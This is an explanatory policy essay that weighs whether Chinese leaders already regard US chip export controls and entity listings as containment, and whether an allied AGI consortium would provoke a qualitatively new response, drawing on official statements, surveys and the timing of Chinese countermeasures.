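# Whether Beijing already views US AI policy as containment, and what an allied AGI project would add

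## The two arguments and how to test them

In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to the advanced computer chips that train artificial intelligence (AI). Washington has since widened those export controls, put more Chinese firms on a trade blacklist and limited American investment in Chinese technology, although it has loosened some of the chip rules. China's leaders call these restrictions containment. Some Western researchers have discussed a further step, in which the United States and its allies would build the most powerful kind of AI in a single formal project that excludes China.

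Beijing, meaning the Communist Party leadership and the government it runs, would presumably dislike an allied AGI project, but people disagree about how much difference the project would make. Some argue that Chinese leaders are already so sure of American hostility that it would provoke them little further. Others argue that it would be a new kind of threat, whatever Beijing already believes.

### The terms

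Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and adds that far more capable AI may soon follow.

An allied consortium, or joint AGI project, is a formal project in which the United States and allied governments build AGI together, without China. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches one in which the United States, allied democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, and the big AI companies would pool money and chips for the largest training runs. Belfield models it on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and its allies help to pay for.

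The American diplomat George Kennan introduced the word "containment" in July 1947, in an article for *Foreign Affairs*, the journal published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He signed it "X" because he still worked for the State Department. CFR's *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* quotes the key phrase, a "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". Kennan then warned that the policy had nothing to do with threats or bluster, according to the text in CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Cold War*.

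The Chinese word for containment, *ezhi* (遏制), covers more than Kennan's policy did. Da (2014), in *US Has Not Been Trying to Simply 'Contain' China*, distinguished the Cold War strategy against the Soviet bloc from a looser sense, finding ways to stop an unfriendly country's power from growing any further. Da, who then ran the American studies institute at a Beijing think tank, allowed that some people in Washington might want containment in the looser sense but doubted they could achieve it, since China had risen through its ties with the rest of the world. Today's dispute is mostly about this looser sense, a policy of limiting a rival's power by restricting its access, partners and growth.

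The official American account is narrower. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke of a "high fence around a small yard". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) explains that this meant cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance and letting broader trade continue. A 2021 Pacific Forum essay shows why this might not reassure Beijing. The writer considered American policy defensive, but when they tried to imagine a real containment strategy, it "looked awfully similar to existing policy".

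### The arguments in premises

The already-convinced argument runs like this:

1. Export controls, blacklists and investment limits have convinced China's leaders that the United States means to contain China.
2. Leaders who are already convinced learn almost nothing about American intent from one more hostile measure.
3. How hard China hits back depends on what its leaders believe about American intent.
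4. So an allied consortium would draw little hostile response beyond what China would have done anyway.

The extra response that one new measure causes is its marginal provocation, and people who accept this argument put the consortium's close to zero.

The closest published argument concerns chips. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that strict export controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency. Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a weak point more than a decade ago, and they know that Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Other sources give dates consistent with this. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), which favours the controls, traces China's state spending on chips to 2014. That same year, eight years before the chip controls, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS,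 2014) described worry about American containment as pervasive in Chinese security assessments.

However, the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that each new control law still strengthens China's commitment to making its own chips. If that is right, the already-convinced argument fails even for chips, where it should be strongest.

The qualitative-escalation argument starts from what a consortium would be for:

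1. Export controls slow China down, whereas a consortium would try to get the United States and its allies to AGI first.
2. Chinese leaders might conclude that whoever reaches AGI first could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. Governments react to a looming shift in power, and not only to what they think of a rival's present intentions.
4. So a consortium could draw a new kind of response even from leaders whose opinion of American intent had not moved at all.

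Rendall and colleagues point out that states afraid of a rival's decisive advantage have sometimes gone to war to prevent it. They are cautious about applying this to AI because superintelligence is still theoretical, policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to picture either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

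China could also respond in ways milder than war. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, lists several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single Western project might prompt China to centralise and speed up its own work, try harder to steal the trained models, or blockade Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production sits. Forethought considers the net effect of centralising very unclear, though its best guess is that the race between the US and China would intensify. The paper compares one Western project with several, so it bears only indirectly on an allied consortium.

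Including allies could also make a project less alarming to Beijing. Belfield argues that Beijing would fear a surprise attack less from a joint project than from a purely American one, because a president would struggle to secretly bring allies and companies into such a plan. This is a fair point about the choice between those two projects, but a joint project might still alarm Beijing more than no project. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) names a further alternative, a control regime that includes China.

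### Intent, danger and response

The phrase "already convinced" combines three things that can change separately: what Chinese leaders think the United States wants, how much harm they think it could do to China and how soon, and how they respond. Their response also depends on what China can do and what it would have to give up. They may be certain that the United States is hostile and still not act until they think the danger has grown.

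Chinese strategists have held something like this combination of views, with a firm belief about US intent and a modest estimate of the danger. Wuthnow and Ji studied Chinese writing on the Biden administration's strategy and found that observers saw an alliance-based effort to contain China and expected it to fail. These observers thought most states would not sacrifice relations with China for the limited money and resources Washington could offer. If allied governments signed up to a costly joint AGI project, Chinese strategists would learn much more about Washington's ability to get its allies to act than about its intentions.

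AGI may be another gap of this sort. Rendall and colleagues judge that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. A Chinese leader can be sure that Washington wants to hold China back without having thought much about what American AGI would mean.

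### What one more signal does to a belief

Some invented numbers show how much of the already-convinced argument is sound. Suppose a Chinese leader is 90 percent sure that the United States means to contain China. Washington then does something that would be three times as likely if it were bent on containment as if it were not. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds:

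- 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 3 gives 27 to 1, which is 27/28, or about 96 percent.
- 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 1, which is 75 percent.

So the same act moves an undecided leader by 25 points and a convinced one by about 6. A stronger signal would not reverse this. If the act were ten times as likely under containment, the convinced leader would reach 98.9 percent, a gain of about 9 points, and no signal could add more than 10.

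The same calculation supports the argument less well when the evidence is reassuring. An act only a third as likely if US policy is containment as if it is not would lower the convinced leader's belief in containment from 90 percent to 75. Someone already near certainty has more room to move down than up. Leaders might, however, see a concession as a tactic that a containing power would use as readily as a friendly one, in which case it would not change their belief. Bresnick takes roughly this view of a temporary pause in the chip controls, arguing that it leaves China's expectation of future cut-offs unchanged.

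All of this supports the claim that convinced leaders learn little about intent. It supports the conclusion about provocation only if their response depends solely on what they believe about intent. People who make the argument in conversation tend to leave that premise out, and it looks doubtful when stated. A consortium could greatly raise the leaders' estimate of the danger while their confidence about intent rose only from 90 to 96 percent, especially with stakes as large as AGI's.

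A decent reply is that Beijing has already taken the danger into account too. American companies are already trying to build AGI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build it, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Perhaps a formal project would only confirm what Chinese leaders expect. But the argument then works only if they are convinced about both American intent and AGI, and there is much less public evidence that they are convinced about AGI.

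### How to tell what Beijing thinks

Outsiders have to infer the views of a small and secretive leadership, and some kinds of evidence deserve far more weight than others. A reasonable order, strongest first, is:

1. Leaders' speeches, above all speeches in Chinese to Party audiences, since Xi Jinping has concentrated so much authority in one pair of hands.
2. Party texts such as congress reports, which officials have to study and act on.
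3. Costly actions, such as subsidies, new laws and retaliation that hurts Chinese firms as well.
4. Interviews with Chinese experts and surveys of them, which can be candid but come at second hand.
5. Spokespeople's set phrases.

Costly actions are the best evidence of what Beijing will do, but they are weaker evidence of what it believes because the same action can fit several beliefs. China might subsidise chipmakers because it fears containment, or to pursue growth or national prestige.

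For the top two kinds, it matters whether one reads the Chinese text or a translation. *Xi Jinping in His Own Words* argues that Beijing deliberately mistranslates many official texts for foreign audiences and leaves others untranslated, and that the Chinese versions show hostility toward the United States and a deep fear of subversion.

Hass (2023), in *China's Response to American-led "Containment and Suppression"*, shows how different kinds of evidence can corroborate one another. Xi said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were containing and suppressing China. Hass considers this remark alongside Xi's October 2022 report to the Party congress, the first to give national security its own section, and the account of a senior Chinese scholar whom officials regularly consult, who described a mood of being under hostile pressure. Hass also cites China's actions.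 Its leaders held 38 exchanges with European counterparts in the first half of 2023, which Hass reads as an effort to keep Europe from aligning with Washington, and work on domestic chips became more urgent after the export controls. Agreement across these four kinds of evidence is much stronger support than the quotation alone. The urgency over chips also counts somewhat against the idea that China's response had already reached its maximum.

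Set phrases rank last as evidence because a spokesperson would repeat them whether or not anyone senior believed them. In the sum above, such a phrase is about as likely either way, so hearing it should barely change an observer's view. John Hemmings, writing for the Lowy Institute, goes further, arguing that Beijing has fostered calculated messages to confuse Western countries about its concerns, "real or imagined".

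Accusing Washington of containment also helps Beijing at home, because it gives the public a foreign cause for domestic trouble and a reason to close ranks behind the Party. According to a CFR analysis, Xi's March 2023 remark amounted to blaming Washington for many of Beijing's problems. By that summer, Hass writes, those problems were weak consumer demand, a property slump and record youth unemployment. The accusation may still be sincere, since leaders often believe what it suits them to say, but its usefulness at home makes a louder accusation poor evidence of a stronger belief.

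Beijing is also divided, and even people who agree about American intent disagree about how to respond. Da disputed the containment label in a mass-circulation Chinese newspaper, counting five separate strands in American pressure: binding China with international rules, pushing back against particular moves, balancing it with stronger allies, trying to change its ideology, and restricting certain industries and technologies. Each calls for its own reply, and Da warned that treating them all as containment would leave a cold war as the only option. Wuthnow and Ji found a later version of the same disagreement, over how far to stress stability and cooperation and how far to prepare for a protracted struggle.

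### What surveys show

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks Chinese experts whether the United States is containing China. The nearest substitute is *Surveying the Experts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which asked US experts at the end of 2025 how they think China sees the United States. About half chose "strategic competitor", 5 percent chose a normal partner, and none chose a close partner.

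The most direct poll of the Chinese public on this question is *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Da is the report's first-listed author. The survey ran online in July and September 2025 and received 2,000 valid responses. Of the respondents, 78.84 percent agreed that the United States is "attempting to contain China's development and rise", while 12.95 percent thought it wanted healthy competition and 14.88 percent thought it wanted cooperation.

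Yet in the same survey, average favourability toward the United States rose from 1.85 to 2.38 out of 5 in a year, and 47 percent of respondents were optimistic about relations over the next five years. Belief in containment evidently doesn't stop other attitudes from shifting. When respondents rated 17 threats to China, competition with the United States came first at 3.60 out of 5, technological blockade third at 3.28, and uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI thirteenth at 2.86. This suggests that people who believed in containment were not especially alarmed about AGI, but it is only a hint, because the item was about AI that nobody controls rather than AI that Americans control.

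A telephone poll also suggests that Chinese opinion of the United States can shift. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports on interviews with 1,002 adults between April 25 and June 16, 2025, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Eighty-three percent said the United States was not a friend to China. A tariff truce came on May 12, midway through the fieldwork, and the share calling the United States a friend rose from 13 percent before the truce to 20 percent after. The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025) interprets the poll as showing that most Chinese believe the United States is determined to contain China's rise.

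Opinion can harden as quickly. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), a joint project with Emory University, reports that 61 percent of 1,428 respondents saw the United States as a threat to China's national security in July and August 2025. Between late October and the start of January 2026, 73 percent of 2,506 respondents did. The earlier survey was preliminary, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. The threats people most often had in mind were Taiwan (83 percent) and trade (80 percent), well ahead of any others.

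These figures are better evidence of what the public thinks than of what the leadership thinks. Kafura and colleagues warn of self-censorship and a closed media environment, so respondents may be repeating what official media have told them. When CISS tested the effect of news, people who had read no reports beforehand rated the United States 40.67 out of 100, compared with 35.27 for those who had read negative reports and 48.05 for those who had read positive ones. Public opinion may still constrain the leadership. Some 85 percent of the Tsinghua sample backed trade countermeasures, most often to safeguard national dignity, and Dina Smeltz, who worked on the telephone poll, told The Star that Beijing had at times struggled to rein in opinion when it became too militant.

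### Four questions

Both arguments predict something about how Beijing reacts to particular American measures, so a record of such measures can test them. Four questions apply to each:

1. What did Washington do? The scope matters, and so does whether allies took part and whether the aim was to slow China or to get ahead of it.
2. What did Beijing say, and who said it, in which language and to whom?
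3. What did Beijing do? A countermeasure is a step that imposes a cost in reply, and a verbal protest does not count as one.
4. Did the new measure change the response, compared with what China would have done without it?

The last is the hardest, because China was often moving in the same direction already. Given its chip spending since 2014, for example, a new factory is not necessarily a response to the latest export control. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using a comparison group. It counts how often software developers copied openly available language-model code to work on it around major US policy events. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects with Chinese ties and by only 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around export controls that directly cut access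 to computing power. The pattern is a correlation, and it covers developers rather than the Politburo, but it suggests that reactions still varied with the kind of measure.

Governments have no clean comparison group, so the best available check is usually whether, soon after a measure, Beijing did something it had not already been doing or planning. If the already-convinced argument is right, Beijing's response should stay roughly level as measures accumulate, whatever their type. If the qualitative-escalation argument is right, the response should jump when the type changes, for instance when allies formally join or the purpose becomes openly military.

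## The chip controls of October 2022

American officials relied on something close to the already-convinced argument when they wrote the chip rule of October 2022. They judged that China was already doing all it could to stop depending on American chips, so the United States would lose little from a much harsher control that it was not going to lose anyway. Gregory Allen sets out this reasoning in CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, written in spring 2023, and largely agrees with it. Beijing's behaviour over the next two years suggests the officials were right about one kind of response and wrong about another.

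### What the rule covered

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, issued a rule aimed at Chinese AI, supercomputing and chipmaking. Most earlier controls had depended on who was buying or what they meant to do with the goods. This one applied to China as a whole. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), has five main parts:

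1. Chips. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that passed two thresholds at once. For processing power, BIS multiplied the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip doing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers meets it exactly, and so does one doing 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. For the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, BIS set the limit at 600 gigabytes a second. Developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, so a slow link weakens the whole cluster.
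2. Supercomputers. Exporters needed a licence for chips and computer parts bound for any Chinese machine above a set size, roughly 100 million billion high-precision operations a second.
3. Chipmaking tools. BIS listed certain machines that lay down very thin films of metal. It also required a licence for any item under its authority, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that the item was for a Chinese factory making advanced chips.
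4. People. American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to ship or service equipment for those factories, even if the equipment had nothing American in it.
5. Foreign-made goods. BIS claimed authority over chips made abroad with certain American software, technology or machinery. Lawyers call this a foreign direct product rule. A Chinese firm can design an AI chip, for instance, but the contract manufacturers able to make it use American design software and American machines, so they need BIS's permission to send it to China.

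The announcement accompanying the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists the factory thresholds: processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below with three-dimensional transistors, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and storage chips with at least 128 layers.

BIS told its staff to presume denial for most of these goods, so an applicant had to show why it should get a licence. For factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies, staff reviewed applications case by case. This exception mattered most to Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, which had tens of billions of dollars of equipment there.

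BIS justified the controls on military grounds, citing China's use of advanced computing in nuclear weapons design, battlefield planning and surveillance. Earlier limits on American engineers and companies generally applied only when they knew they were helping a prohibited military project. BIS now argued that China had mixed its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that outsiders often could not know this, so it required Americans to get licences to support advanced chipmaking in China, whatever its purpose. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude from this reasoning that BIS would never treat an advanced Chinese chip factory as civilian.

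The United States could not do this alone for long, because Japanese and Dutch firms make many of the machines that chip factories need. Washington spent the winter persuading both governments, and in March 2023 they announced controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. Japan's took effect that July and the Netherlands' in September. Allen finds that the three countries' controls together cover nearly every type of advanced chipmaking machine. Each government wrote its own rule under its own law, without a treaty or common institution, which is a much looser arrangement than a consortium with a shared budget and shared chips.

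The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has made two major changes to tighten the rule. In October 2023, after public comments, it dropped the link-speed test because Nvidia had been selling versions of its best chips with slower links to China. It also extended licensing to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more kinds of tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on. It also added about 140 names to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled goods may not be exported without a licence.

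### The lead Washington wanted

Three weeks before the rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind it. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described the old approach to export controls as a "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough, and that in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

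Under a sliding scale, Washington raises the limit every few years as technology improves, so the rival keeps progressing but stays behind. According to Allen, the Biden administration meant to keep the October 2022 limits fixed, so that the gap would grow each year as the rest of the world advanced. He adds that the rule also pushed Chinese chipmakers below the level they had already reached.

Sullivan never used the word containment in the speech. He named only three families of technology as especially important (computing, biotechnology and clean energy), which fits the "small yard". But he praised the controls that the United States and its allies had put on Russia that year, saying such measures could impose costs on adversaries and even degrade their forces over time. Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), an American law firm's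 note to clients, called the rule part of a new approach to "technology containment" and traced it to Sullivan's speech.

The speech also blurs the distinction between slowing China down and racing ahead of it, which the qualitative-escalation argument relies on. Sullivan presented the controls alongside $52 billion in subsidies for American chipmaking and closer technology ties with allies, all meant to keep the United States ahead. A consortium would differ in pooling the work itself and aiming for AGI, but staying as far ahead as possible was already official policy in September 2022.

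### What Beijing said

Beijing's first replies were fairly routine statements from its ministries. On 8 October 2022 a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" (The Independent, *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips*, 2022). The commerce ministry followed on 10 October. *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022) quotes an official who called the rule an act of "scientific and technological hegemony" that would also hurt American exporters.

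The same official welcomed the removal of nine Chinese organisations from a separate American watchlist as proof that the two sides could solve such problems by cooperating. This would be an odd remark from someone who thought American hostility was fixed, though officials may add such lines out of habit. On the same day, the state-run China Daily (2022) carried blunter comments, which described the rule as part of a systematic push "to contain China's rise in technology".

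On 12 December China requested consultations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). Wang's *China files WTO suit against US over chip export controls* quotes the commerce ministry calling the rule "a typical practice of trade protectionism". The Sun Malaysia's *China starts WTO dispute against US chip export curbs* notes that consultations are only the first step in a long procedure. The United States had also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body for years, so any ruling against it could stall on appeal. The complaint did Washington no harm and counts as one of China's protests.

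On 6 March 2023, five months after the rule, Xi himself told political advisers from the private business sector that Western countries led by the United States had carried out all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. He said this in Chinese to a domestic audience, which makes it strong evidence of what Beijing believes. Michigan Public's *China accuses U.S. of containment and warns of potential conflict* (2023) explains that top Chinese leaders rarely criticise a country by name and usually refer to "some countries".

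The next day foreign minister Qin Gang went further, saying that what Washington calls competition "is all-round containment and suppression, a zero-sum game of life and death". He also rejected American talk of "guardrails", the channels and rules meant to keep competition from turning into conflict, as a demand that China not fight back when hit. The State Department denied wanting to contain, suppress or hold back China.

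It isn't clear that the chip controls prompted any of this. Manoj Kewalramani, who studies Chinese official language at the Takshashila Institution in India, thought the trigger might have been the Chinese balloon the United States shot down in February, and did not expect policy to change much. Scott Kennedy of CSIS thought naming the United States might prepare the way for tougher action. Kennedy mostly proved right, though the balloon may still explain the timing.

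Xi then raised the controls with Biden directly. At their summit in California in November 2023, according to the Chinese account, he complained of export controls, investment screening and sanctions, and said that holding back China's technology amounted to containing its development and depriving its people of their right to develop. In a phone call in April 2024, he warned that if the United States insisted on containing China's high-tech development, China would not sit back and watch. In Lima that November, he told Biden that a "small yard, high fence" was not how a great power should behave, and listed China's right to development among four red lines.

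The ministries' language hardly changed. In October 2023 the commerce ministry said it "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" the tightened rule, according to China Daily's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023). In June 2026 its spokesperson He Yongqian was still accusing Washington of abusing export controls in the name of national security, according to Business Today's *China Accuses US Of Undermining Global Semiconductor Supply Order* (2026). The spokespeople's statements alone would therefore miss the change in Xi's words to Biden, which moved from a complaint to a warning. The warning was conditional, which suggests that he thought American policy might still change.

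### Whether the belief came first

Xi's March 2023 remark helps to date the belief. The Chinese text, as printed in Wenhui Bao (2023), places the containment within the five years since the 19th Party Congress of October 2017, and almost all of that period had passed before the chip rule. The remark was partly self-congratulatory, since Xi listed American pressure beside Covid and a slowing economy as difficulties the Party had overcome, but he was plainly describing something that had begun before the previous autumn.

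Allen's study offers the best evidence for an earlier date. He argues that the turning point was April 2018, when the United States barred ZTE, China's second-largest telecommunications equipment company, from buying American chips. ZTE had sold equipment to Iran in breach of sanctions, pleaded guilty, and then broken the terms of its settlement. Within months it was close to bankruptcy, and it survived only because President Trump stepped in at Xi's request. Allen draws on three kinds of evidence for what followed:

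- Research on weak points. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper ran a series on technologies that China could get only from foreign suppliers. It identified 35, and seven of them concerned chips directly.
- Leaders' speeches. In November 2018 Xi said that foreign technology was becoming harder to obtain and that this was forcing China onto "the road of self-reliance". State outlets cut the phrase from their international editions. In September 2020 he compared the effort to China's nuclear weapons programme.
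- Policy and money. The central government put another $35 billion into its main chip fund in 2019, after an initial $21 billion in 2014. In July 2020 the cabinet's Document No. 8 exempted most Chinese chip companies from import duties and profit taxes. Chinese firms built up stocks of chips and machines far beyond what they needed at the time.

The censored phrase is strong evidence because officials had a reason to hide it. A government complaining only for effect would have wanted foreigners to hear it. The spending is weaker evidence because it began before the ZTE case. But the shift toward replacing American suppliers, even where other investments would have earned more, is hard to explain unless Beijing feared being cut off.

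Allen's texts show that, before October 2022, Chinese leaders no longer trusted the United States as a supplier of chips and expected worse to come. This is narrower than believing that Washington means to limit China's power in general. They could even have drawn a milder lesson from the ZTE case, since the company had broken the law twice and Trump let it off when Xi asked. Allen also writes that the timing, breadth and sophistication of the October 2022 rule clearly surprised Beijing. So its leaders had largely settled their view of American intent before the rule, but they still underestimated what Washington could and would do to them.

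Not all Chinese scholars have agreed with this pessimistic reading. Da's objection that American policy mixed several aims dates from 2014, long before the ZTE case. Wuthnow and Ji found some writers still urging stability and cooperation during the Biden years, but they disagreed with the hawks mostly over how to respond. It is hard to name a prominent Chinese scholar who read the chip rule itself as benign.

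Shi Yinhong, of Renmin University in Beijing, takes a middle position. McDonald (2023), in *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy*, quotes him calling the substance of the March remarks "China's long-term stance". But Shi also said that the official view had improved when Xi met Biden in Bali in November 2022, a month after the chip rule, and had soured again over arms sales to Taiwan, American criticism of China's stance on Ukraine and new listings of Chinese firms. If so, the leaders' basic conviction held steady while their mood changed with events. Drew Thompson, of the National University of Singapore, went further in the same article. He thought that Chinese leaders could come to see the United States as a partner if perceptions and interests changed.

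### What Beijing did, and how soon

China's first response was slow enough to look like weakness. Apart from the protests and the WTO complaint, officials reportedly considered more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) in new chip subsidies, but by January 2023 the plan was reportedly on hold. The pace then picked up, and regulators delayed or blocked nearly every merger involving an American chip company. On 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its controls, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. In May it ruled that Micron had failed and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. Allen had estimated that shutting Micron out entirely would cost it $3.3 billion a year in sales. The actual penalty was smaller, but he considered even the review and the merger delays more serious than anything China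 had done over ZTE.

In July 2023 Beijing announced that exporters would need licences to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, radar and fibre optics, of which China produces most of the world's supply. Similar steps followed more quickly after later American measures:

| American or allied measure | Chinese countermeasure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, 7 October 2022 | Security review of Micron, 31 March 2023 | 175 days |
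| Dutch tool controls published, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports, 3 July 2023 | 3 days |
| First big tightening, 17 October 2023 | Licences for exports of some graphite, 20 October 2023 | 3 days |
| Second big tightening, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, 3 December 2024 | 1 day |

Pairing the measures this way involves some guesswork. Beijing did not present its 2023 licences as retaliation, they applied to every destination, and officials must have prepared them well before the three days in question. Still, by December 2024 China was responding overnight and naming the United States as the target. That escalation does not fit the argument that Beijing was already convinced, which predicts a constant response.

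If China's leaders already held this belief, the most likely reason their response grew is that China had become better able to hurt its opponents. In April 2020 Xi had called for making foreign supply chains depend on China, so that it could deter others by threatening to cut them off. That idea predates the chip rule, as does some of the law behind it. But in spring 2023 Allen still thought Beijing had judged that restrictions on minerals would probably do it more harm than good, and within weeks Beijing was using them. Leaders can hold the same belief about American intent for years and act on it differently once they have a way to hurt opponents and have seen it work. This counts against the premise that China's response depends on what its leaders think Washington wants.

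The allies' role may also matter. China's serious countermeasures began around the time Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls, and Beijing directed much of its pressure at them. Days after Japan published its draft rules, Qin told his Japanese counterpart that Japan "should not help a villain do evil" and reminded him that Washington had once squeezed Japan's chip industry. China's ambassador to the Netherlands promised consequences. Allen suspects that the real audience was South Korea, Germany and the European Union, which had not yet joined. Punishing Micron also gave South Korea an incentive to stay out, since Samsung and SK Hynix could take Micron's sales.

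That would fit the qualitative-escalation argument, in which allied participation changes the kind of threat. But the dates fit other explanations nearly as well, because a government needs months to prepare its first serious reply anyway. Beijing did work hard to try to keep allies out of a fairly loose arrangement, so it would probably try at least as hard against a formal consortium.

China's drive to make its own chips seems to fit better with American officials' view that it was already at full effort before the rule. "On a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven," one told Allen. In May 2024 the central government launched a third round of its chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds together. The earlier rounds came in 2014 and 2019, so a third was due in 2024 regardless of the controls. The rule may have increased the amount,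 but nobody can say by how much.

Companies had more room to change than the government did. Chinese chip factories had long hesitated to buy Chinese machines because foreign ones worked better, and official pressure had only partly overcome this. An American chip executive told Allen that Beijing hardly needed a policy against American chips, because Washington's actions were "plenty frightening" and would themselves persuade Chinese firms to avoid them. The rule may therefore have sped up self-reliance even though China's leaders already wanted it as much as they could, an effect that is missed by looking only at leaders' beliefs.

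*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulates such responses with language models, using the October 2022 controls as its running example. The simulations are weak evidence about real leaders, because the benchmark doesn't score the simulated actions against what governments did and the models may be reproducing the episode from their training data.

### What the controls did to Chinese AI

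The rule damaged Chinese chipmaking immediately. Allen judged that it had set leading Chinese chip firms back by years, and Apple cancelled a plan to buy storage chips for iPhones from YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. A chip factory needs a complete set of machines, so a Chinese company that learned to build one advanced tool gained little until others had built the rest.

Chinese AI developers had more ways around the controls. Nvidia designed chips for China that kept nearly all the processing power of the restricted ones but had slower connections between chips, and one researcher estimated that this reduced overall performance by less than 10 percent. Chinese firms could also legally rent computing power from data centres abroad, which a US rule restricted in November 2026. Smuggling chips was easy in small quantities but much harder at the scale needed to train a large model.

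Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, one of the chips Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. They also compared the topics of Chinese and American research papers and found that, after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into techniques that need less computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. Chinese companies also began releasing many more open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. By late 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, and they trailed the best American systems by some months.

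It is hard to say how much of China's support for open-source AI was a reaction to the controls. Both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the controls tightened, and China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 already backed open-source communities. Releasing models openly is also a good way for a company with few foreign customers to win some. But it makes Chinese firms less exposed to being cut off, and in 2026 Xi publicly called for more of it. Allen reports that Xi and other senior leaders regard leadership in AI as a foundation of future military and economic power, so it is a little surprising that Beijing seldom mentioned AI when it discussed the chip rule. In the official accounts, Xi's complaints to Biden concern China's right to develop and don't mention AGI.

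## Entity listings, from Huawei to the affiliates rule

Unlike the chip rule, the Entity List names organisations one by one, and for years Beijing did little more than protest new listings. In September 2025 Washington extended the list's restrictions to companies that the listed organisations own. Ten days later China announced its most far-reaching export controls yet. Xi had accused the United States of containment more than two years earlier, so a new view of American intent is unlikely to explain the stronger response.

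### How a listing works

The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations go on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the Departments of Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury take part. The committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote (Federal Register, 2025), so any one department can keep an organisation on the list. Ben Gurion University in Israel went onto the list in February 1997 over concerns about nuclear proliferation and stayed there until December 2020.

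To list an organisation, the committee needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or might well do so. The committee doesn't need a court verdict, or even a past offence.

Each entry states which goods need a licence and how officials will judge applications. For most Chinese companies, the licence requirement covers everything under American export rules, even ordinary goods. Many entries carry the same presumption of denial as the chip rule, while others allow case-by-case review. Unlike the Treasury's harshest sanctions, a listing does not freeze a company's assets or stop Americans from buying its products.

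### Huawei, SMIC and the batch of December 2024

The US Commerce Department added Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, to its Entity List on 16 May 2019. Exporters needed a licence to supply the company with any goods subject to US export controls, and applications faced a presumption of denial. The notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cites a 13-count US indictment that accused Huawei of supplying Iran in breach of sanctions and deceiving the officials who enforce them.

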